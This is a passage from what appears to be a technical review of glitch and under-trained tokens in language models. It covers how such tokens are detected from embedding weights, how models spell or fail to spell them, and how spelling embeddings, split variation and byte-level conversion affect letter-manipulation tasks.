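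### Spelling trees from GPT-3

Watkins examined such cases more closely in *The “spelling miracle”*. GPT-3 spelled about 85% of ordinary tokens correctly when the prompt showed " table" as T-A-B-L-E and asked for another string in the same format. For glitch tokens, Watkins left out the example and used a tool called SpellGPT, which builds a tree of likely spellings. At each step it follows up to five letters, rather than only the most probable one, and it drops a branch when the combined probability of its letters falls below 1%.

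Watkins built trees for 124 tokens that GPT-3 had trouble repeating. Of these, 67 consisted only of letters, and the most probable first letter was correct for about 13 of them (20%). GPT-J got the first letter right for 96.7% of ordinary tokens. Always answering "s" would be correct for 9% of GPT-J's tokens, so 20% is better than that, but the sample is too small to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

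Here are some of the spellings in the trees:

| Token | Likely spellings |
|---|---|
| " Leilan" | LIANNA, LIANIA, LEIRAN |
| " strutConnector" | CAIN, CARR, CATER |
| " TheNitromeFan" | ROBERTLO, ROLLINSON, ROLLISON |
| " gmaxwell" | begins with GREG |
| " Dragonbound" | begins with DEVIL, DEMON or DINOSAUR |
| " petertodd" | begins with NA or NO |

GPT-3's spellings of " Leilan" are nearly right. With " gmaxwell", the user name of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, GPT-3 seems to have connected the token with him and started to spell his first name. If so, the correct first letter is a coincidence. Similarly, " Dragonbound" comes from a Japanese game about monsters, and the token's tree contains monsters.

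A few occurrences of a token may be enough for this sort of partial knowledge. The words around a token always reveal something about its topic, but only a few contexts, such as an alphabetical list or a differently split variant of the same name, reveal anything about its letters. A model trained on a handful of Bitcoin discussions that mention " gmaxwell" could easily learn whose name it is without learning anything about how to spell it.

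When the embedding contains no information about a token's spelling, GPT-3 seems to default to common word beginnings. For a quarter of the 124 tokens, the most probable first letter was I, and the most frequent sequences across the trees included THE, INTER and INDEPENDENT. The defaults differ between models: the GPT-3 model in the table nearly always began " petertodd" with N, while a smaller one tended to begin it with P.

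Early errors also matter more for these tokens. After N-O-T, GPT-3 often stopped spelling the token and wrote a sentence instead, still one letter at a time. Watkins suggests that the letters so far no longer looked like an attempt to spell a word, so the model predicted a message in the same format. With an ordinary token, attention to the token itself could correct the spelling. The longest and strangest messages are weak evidence about the model, however, because Watkins chose which branches to follow.

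Context also affects how models spell some ordinary tokens. GPT-3 spelled the fragment "uthor" as AUTHOR and "earance" as APPEARANCE. Such fragments usually occur inside the same few words, so the training text gives the model good evidence about the spelling of the whole word, but less about where in the word the token begins.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

To find these tokens without prompting a model about its entire vocabulary, Land and Bartolo use the length of a token's embedding as their first indicator. Training adjusts a token's row in the embedding table only when the token occurs in the input, but many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If each step shrinks a row by 0.001%, a row that gets no other updates has less than 1% of its original length after 500,000 steps. Very short embeddings therefore belong to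 tokens that rarely or never occurred in the training data.

The second indicator uses the rows of the output matrix. At every step, training lowers the scores of all the tokens that did not come next. The row of a token that never comes next only ever moves away from the model's typical final vector, so all such rows end up pointing in a similar direction. To find that direction, Land and Bartolo average the rows of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders. If u is this average and Uᵢ the output row for token i, the indicator is one minus their cosine similarity:

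dᵢ = 1 − cos(Uᵢ, u)

A token with a value near zero is probably under-trained. Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use the same matrix for input and output. In these models, every row changes at every training step, so a row's length is uninformative, and Land and Bartolo use the second indicator instead.

In OLMo, an open model whose training text is public, both indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in that text, even among common tokens.

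For each model, they then tested the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious values, leaving out fragments of characters and entries that the tokenizer never produces. They used three prompts that made it as easy as possible for the model to write the token. One showed a device that had already repeated the token many times, another showed a conversation in which an assistant repeats unknown strings, and the third repeated the token over and over. If the token's probability stayed below 1% in all three, they counted it as confirmed to be hardly trained on.

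| Model | Tokenizer | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own, built from the model's training text | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's, slightly extended | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | large multilingual vocabulary | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | same as Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 800 |

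The first four rows support the explanation of how under-trained tokens arise. GPT-J and OLMo use tokenizers taken from other models and have far more under-trained tokens than those models do. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on the confirmed list for GPT-J but not for GPT-2.

Across most models, 5% to 50% of the candidates were confirmed as under-trained, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. Testing all of OLMo's tokens found only slightly more than testing the top 2%. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different counts, so the result also depends on the model. The prompts test whether a model can write a token, which isn't quite the same as whether it can read one. An under-trained token's output row may prevent the model from repeating it even if its embedding contains something useful. Asking the model to spell the token avoids this problem, because it only has to write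 single letters.

### A broader test

A common test for glitch tokens comes from *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). After three worked examples, a model has to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length. If it fails any of these tasks, the token counts as a glitch token. Li and colleagues tested seven models with three tokenizers and found 7,895 glitch tokens, which they sorted into five types.

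| Type | Example | GPT-4 (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words joined together | "ByPrimaryKey" | 2.9 | 20.0 |
| Letters that don't form a word | " davidjl" | 6.3 | 27.4 |
| No letters at all | ")((((" | 47.6 | 5.0 |
| Letters mixed with other symbols | "\GeneratedValue" | 34.8 | 1.9 |
| Characters outside basic English text | "réalis" | 8.4 | 45.6 |

In GPT-4, more than four-fifths of the glitch tokens therefore contain punctuation or similar symbols, and nearly half have no letters to spell.

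Li and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers into small spelling mistakes, admissions of inability, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question and random characters. In the spelling task, small mistakes were the most common in five of the seven models, at 33% to 47%. For example, one GPT-3 model spelled "StreamerBot" as "Streamer". Unrelated answers, such as "NESTARD" for "oreAndOnline", made up 3% to 18%. The small mistakes may not show that models usually have partial knowledge of tokens they hardly met in training, because they include GPT-3.5's spelling of an ordinary word, "hierarchy", as "hypherarchy".

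Two other results show that many of these tokens can't be under-trained. First, glitch tokens made up over 2% of the text in three popular collections of instructions and chats, and one in 15 tokens in the smallest collection for Vicuna-13B. Tokens that common are unlikely to be rare in the training text. Second, Llama 2 7B and 13B have the same vocabulary and learned from the same data, so each token was equally rare for both, but their lists of glitch tokens overlapped by only 34%.

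Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, and built a faster detector, GlitchHunter, that searches for clusters of these tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later alternative, GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model's predictions especially uncertain.

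### How many glitch tokens are under-trained?

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) made the most recent count in *GlitchPatch*, running the three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten open models. They classed 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's as glitch tokens, many times the share that Land and Bartolo found to be under-trained. They also cite reports of similar failures in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

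Tang and colleagues also report how the counts change under narrower definitions. From these figures we can divide the glitch tokens into three groups:

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails repetition | 11,733 | 16,884 |
| Passes repetition but fails spelling | 4,846 | 6,822 |
| Fails only on length | 5,447 | 5,745 |
| All glitch tokens | 22,026 | 29,451 |

About a quarter of Llama's glitch tokens and a fifth of Qwen's are thus tokens that the model can repeat and spell but whose characters it miscounts. Tang and colleagues attribute these failures mostly to the particular token, because the models count the characters correctly in at least 80% of each vocabulary. That doesn't follow, because a model that counts short tokens correctly and often errs on long ones would produce the same result, even if nothing were wrong with any particular token.

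The best available comparison for the number of under-trained tokens is Land and Bartolo's result for Llama 3 8B, an earlier version with a vocabulary of the same size. They confirmed 556 under-trained tokens, which would be 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's glitch tokens. Their criterion was strict, but even if all 2,540 of their candidates were under-trained, the share would be only 12%. A more capable model can handle many of the 8B model's glitch tokens. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, with the same vocabulary, has 15,878 glitch tokens, so it must succeed on at least 6,148 of the tokens that the 8B model fails on.

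The largest group, the tokens the model fails to repeat, is probably a mixture. It may include moderately rare tokens, strings of symbols that are easy to miscopy, and fragments of characters. For fragments that aren't valid text, the scoring requires the model to list and count individual bytes, which is hard no matter how often it has seen the token.

### Feeding in the same string as other tokens

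Many of these failures disappear when the tokenizer splits the same string differently. One model described the glitch token "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. With a space after "fort", the tokenizer produced ordinary tokens, and the model correctly described it as a library of icons.

The simplest repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier. Tang and colleagues found that this fixed 37% of Llama-3.1-8B's glitch tokens but caused failures on 10% of its normal ones, so the total number of failing tokens rose. Deleting a rule can break normal tokens that are built from the glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without "rastructure", the word splits into three pieces that the model handles badly.

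GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens after tokenization, without changing the tokenizer. For each glitch token, a program considers the possible ways to write the same string with normal tokens and ranks them by how reliably the model handles the individual pieces and each pair of neighbouring pieces. It tries the best eight in full prompts and keeps one only if it also passes a separate set of questions. The final score again comes from the original three tasks, which are worded differently from the questions used in the search.

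| Replacement for the glitch token | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed (%) | Qwen3.8-27B, fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The two units from its last merge | 38.4 | 41.9 |
| Single characters or bytes | 47.6 | 51.3 |
| Best pieces found by the search | 85.0 | 87.5 |

GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across the ten models. It can't make normal tokens fail the same test, because it never replaces them. Some of the success comes from trying several splits. When the program tried only the top-ranked split for Qwen, it fixed 71.8%. About 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens, mostly single bytes and other short units, had no alternative split.

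Splitting a string into single characters fixes only about half of the tokens, even though the model then receives the letters directly. A token counts as fixed only if the model succeeds at all three tasks, and Xu and Ma found that separating letters doesn't generally help models count. The search works better because it can choose longer pieces common in the training text.

Earlier repair methods changed the model itself. GlitchProber, which corrects activations while the model runs, fixed 24.6% of the tokens in the same comparison, and GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component, fixed 70.7%. GlitchEdit changes only the glitch token's embedding by mixing in the embeddings of similar normal tokens. It fixed 58.4%, which suggests that the embedding often causes the problem.

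### Is spelling learned token by token?

A model can pass the repetition task after a repair by copying the new pieces without using their letters, so passing is little evidence that it can spell them. But the repair also fixed spelling for many tokens. Before it, Qwen could repeat 6,822 tokens that it couldn't spell. Only 3,681 glitch tokens of any kind remained afterwards, so at least 3,141 of the 6,822 must have passed all three tasks, including spelling. For these strings, Qwen already had the general ability to spell and enough information about the letters in the replacement pieces, but it couldn't get the same letters from the original token.

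This is good evidence that a model has to learn each token's spelling separately. "Infrastructure" contains every letter of "rastructure" in the right order, but a model that handles the longer token can still fail on the shorter one. The result also agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that training T5 to spell some words did little to help it spell other words that were single tokens.

Letter probes work on tokens that were left out of the probes' own training, but this shows only that embeddings store letters in a partly shared format. The model still has to learn each token's letters during training, either in the token's embedding or in later layers. If so, a letter probe that works on ordinary tokens should do little better than guessing on the embeddings of tokens that never occurred in the model's training text. OLMo would be a good model for this test, because its training text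 is public and researchers can count how often each token occurs. They could also measure how many times a token must occur before a probe can read its letters.

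## Does giving a model its spellings help?

If models got letter questions wrong only because tokens hide the letters, a model given the letters should stop making these mistakes. Researchers have supplied the letters in several ways, from adding spellings to the embeddings to replacing tokens with bytes. Others left the input unchanged and trained the model on letter tasks instead. These experiments help separate errors caused by hidden letters from errors in using the letters.

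### Spelling bee embeddings

Rabe and colleagues made one of the smallest changes. Besides the usual vector for each token, their models learn 256 vectors, one for each possible byte. Let e be a token's ordinary embedding and b₁ to b₁₆ the vectors for its first 16 bytes, with padding for shorter tokens. The model then receives e′, the spelling bee embedding:

c = (R₁b₁ + R₂b₂ + … + R₁₆b₁₆) / α

e′ = (e + c) / 2

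Rᵢ rotates a byte's vector by an amount that depends on the byte's position i. Without the rotation, "act" and "cat" would have the same sum c. The constant α keeps c about as long as e. The byte vectors add only about 393,000 parameters to a model with 918 million, and they require almost no extra computation.

Rabe and colleagues trained two versions of this model, which they call "816m", on the same text, one with the spellings and one without. When both were given three worked examples, the version with spellings was more accurate at counting a letter (27.4% versus 12.6%) and at naming the letter in a given position (16.2% versus 10.3%). As mentioned earlier, neither version ever reversed a word correctly.

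Even the improved scores are low. In words of 4 to 10 letters, a letter almost always occurs 0, 1, 2 or 3 times, so a model could get about a quarter of the questions right or more, close to the 27.4% score, by always giving the most common of these answers. About one letter in nine in English is an e, so always answering "e" would roughly match the original 10.3%. These models were small and had no training on the tasks, so they may have lacked a method for using the letters they received.

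### Do spellings help with ordinary text?

The spellings also improved prediction of ordinary text. Rabe and colleagues estimate that an unmodified model would need about 8% more computation to reach the same test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. The advantage was fairly constant for models with 44 million to 816 million parameters, and it persisted when they trained a smaller model on ten times as much text.

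In 2021, Itzhak and Levy found almost no benefit from giving a model its spellings. They trained a set of embeddings to hold each token's spelling, then used them as the starting point for RoBERTa-Large, which they trained on Wikipedia for 24 hours. For comparison, they trained a second copy that started from random embeddings. After the first 1,000 of about 16,000 training steps, the two models' validation losses never differed by more than 0.01.

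One difference is that Itzhak and Levy supplied the spellings only at the start, so training could overwrite them, while the newer models keep the byte vectors in the input throughout. Model size is a less likely explanation, because RoBERTa-Large has about 350 million parameters, well within the range where Rabe and colleagues found a steady gain.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Rabe and colleagues tested several variants of the 816m model:

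| Information added to the token's embedding | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.912 |
| Its spelling | 2.897 |
| Its spelling, without positions | 2.899 |
| The spelling of a randomly chosen token | 2.901 |
| Its first character only | 2.907 |

Wrong spellings give 0.011 of the full 0.015 gain, so most of the improvement must come from something other than the correct letters. The byte vectors may help because many tokens share them, which means that training on one token also adjusts part of the input for others. Correct spellings add only 0.004, which is within Itzhak and Levy's margin of 0.01, although the two losses are not directly comparable.

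Loss is also a poor measure of spelling ability, because ordinary text rarely requires a model to count or rearrange letters. A model could become much better at such tasks without a visible change in loss, and Itzhak and Levy compared only the losses.

### A separate module for characters

Cosma and colleagues let their 10-million-parameter model look up individual characters instead of compressing each spelling into one vector. They added a network of about 1 million parameters that encodes each character and its position in the token. At each token, the model uses attention to access the characters of that token and earlier ones. The main model's input and output are still tokens.

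Models with this module learned the letter tasks early at every vocabulary size. The module also made a large difference on Wikipedia sentences. Supplying the characters in the middle of the network worked best, and reducing the character vectors from 256 numbers to 64 hardly changed the learning curves. Performance on whole-word tasks changed much less, as expected if the module mainly supplies letters.

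The twelve letter tasks include reversing words, on which spelling bee embeddings had no effect. But Cosma and colleagues trained their models on these tasks from the beginning, whereas Rabe and colleagues gave theirs only three examples in a prompt. The twelve tasks don't include counting, and nobody has tested the module in a large language model. The module also has to process a much longer sequence of characters alongside the tokens, which takes more compute.

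### Varying the splits during training

A model can also learn more about spelling if it sees the same word split in different ways. Kaushal and Mahowald had found a small benefit from this in simple word vectors. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) tried it with language models in *StochasTok*. Their method starts from the usual tokens, repeatedly picks one at random, and replaces it with two shorter vocabulary entries that spell the same string. "Example" might become "exam" and "ple". In the standard setting, the method attempts one split for every ten tokens, so the token count grows by at most 10%.

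Sims and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model this way and then fine-tuned it on word games, using the standard splits. The games included finding the longest word, the word containing "ec", or the word with the most n's among "reason", "step", "continent" and "their". The model quickly became almost perfect, while a model that had always received the standard splits could not reach high accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Training this way did not lower scores on standard language benchmarks.

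The method also works on a model that has finished its original training. After 30,000 steps with standard splits, the small model learned the games almost perfectly with 2,000 more steps on varied splits. Another 2,000 steps with standard splits helped much less. GPT-2 improved similarly.

Both models had the same practice on the games, so the difference must come from what they had learned about their tokens beforehand. The games are fairly easy, though, because the model only has to choose among a few words. It can pick "continent" by detecting that the word has more n's than the others, without counting them exactly.

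### Practice without new letters

In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) left the tokens unchanged. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 7,790 words, each paired with the number of times one letter occurs in it, then tested it on 7,790 other words. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Fine-tuned to count | Wrong on r | Wrong on a | Wrong on m |
|---|---|---|---|
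| Nothing | 15.3 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| r | 0.7 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| a | 8.4 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| m | 5.3 | 13.0 | 0.6 |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains. This could explain the improvement on r, because the new words share many tokens with the training words. But it can't explain why training on r also removed most of the errors on m, since the training examples contain no information about m's. GPT-4o must already have had most of that information and learned to use it better. This fits the evidence that some models represent counts they fail to output.

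The letter a is an exception, because training on other letters hardly helped with it. It was also among the hardest letters for probes to detect in GPT-J's embeddings, so GPT-4o may encode less information about which tokens contain it. If so, training on a itself could have supplied the missing information.

Fine-tuning is cheap, but its benefits can be narrow. After Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3, it got better at counting how often a letter occurs in a word but worse at counting how many distinct letters a word has. Conde and colleagues tested their fine-tuned GPT-4o only on counting, so any side effects on its other abilities are unknown.

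### Converting a model to bytes

The most thorough remedy is to replace the tokens with bytes. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the open model Olmo 3 7B to read and write bytes. A small network groups the bytes into patches about as long as tokens, the original layers process the patches, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. The conversion took less than 1% of a typical training budget.

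They also added exercises in which the model had to spell and reverse words, and to swap, delete or replace letters in them. These exercises made up about 0.04% of the training data, and none of the words in them appeared in CUTE, the benchmark of spelling and editing tasks. The original token model received the same additional training as a control.

| Version | CUTE (%) | EXECUTE, several languages (%) |
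|---|---|---|
| Original, with tokens | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Same training as Bolmo, with tokens | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Bolmo, with bytes | 78.6 | 71.6 |

The training accounts for 16.0 of the 21.7 points gained on CUTE, and the bytes for the other 5.7. Minixhofer and colleagues observed that without the exercises, byte models did not learn these skills in such a short training run. Three earlier byte models scored between 50.8% and 54.2% on CUTE, less than the original Olmo 3. One was a version of the model from *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), which reports 99.9% on both of the benchmark's spelling tasks, so a model can spell almost perfectly and still do badly at editing.

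Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for the original. Its mathematics score fell from 55.3% to 48.9%, but the token model scored 49.8% after the same additional training, so switching to bytes caused little of that loss.

In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) went further with Qwen3.8-27B by removing all the longer tokens and leaving the bytes ungrouped, so every layer processed each byte separately. This raised the model's CUTE score without written reasoning from 75.2% to 84.0%. Both versions spelled every test word correctly, but the original inserted letters correctly in only 21.2% of cases, and the byte version, with every letter in its input, in only 44.2%.

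The comparison did not include a token model with the same extra training, so the conversion to bytes may not account for all of the improvement. Written reasoning helped the original model more than the conversion did, raising its CUTE score to 89.4%. The byte version scored 91.2% with reasoning, but it produces Chinese text at a quarter of the original's speed. It also lost some knowledge about Chinese characters. Its accuracy at choosing a character with the same pronunciation as another fell from 96.5% to 57.5%.

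### Hidden letters or faulty steps?

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Byte Language Models*. They trained token and byte models from scratch, fine-tuned them, and tested them on real words and random strings such as "bdj". Tokenizers split random strings into short pieces, which leaves most of the letters visible. The table gives results for models with 3 billion parameters. Scores for finding a letter are adjusted so that guessing gives 0%.

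| Task | Tokens, real words (%) | Tokens, random strings (%) | Bytes, real words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Say whether a letter is present | 78.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Delete a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Replace a letter | 32.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Insert a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Swap two letters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

The token model can swap letters in most random strings, so it has learned the procedure. It fails on real words because it can't apply the procedure to letters inside longer tokens. A habit of writing familiar words probably doesn't explain the failures, since the byte model should have the same habit. However, the random strings may have been shorter, which would make them easier for the token model.

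The token model spells 81.8% of real words correctly but swaps letters correctly in only 18.0%. So it can spell most words but usually can't use the spelling directly in an edit. This is consistent with the benefit of spelling a word out before editing it, as in Xiong and colleagues' method.

*From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) reports the opposite problem in a comparison of another byte-level model with a 7.5-billion-parameter token model. The byte model spelled better (97.3% against 91.5%), but both usually failed to edit words. The byte model swapped letters correctly in 1.9% of cases, against 1.6% for the token model, and was slightly worse at insertion (7.8% against 9.6%). Editing therefore requires both access to the letters and a procedure for changing them, and supplying only one may achieve very little.

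Researchers can also give an ordinary model the letters without retraining it, by splitting its input into single characters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that this improved performance on string manipulation and code by up to 14%. Xu and Ma found no general benefit for counting.

This difference between editing and counting fits the other results. Letters hidden inside tokens explain most of the errors that Wang and colleagues' token model makes when it edits real words or checks them for a letter. In counting, more of the errors seem to come from the computation, at least in large models. GPT-4o made far fewer errors counting m after practice counting r, and models that receive letters one at a time still miscount long sequences.

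Chinese offers a further test because a token model often receives its characters as separate tokens. When Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer splits Chinese Wikipedia, 64% of the tokens are single characters. Yet on four tasks that involve counting, locating or reversing characters, the original model scored 6% to 23% without written reasoning, and the byte version only 25% to 37%. Written reasoning fixed most of these errors in both models, so the characters can't have been missing.
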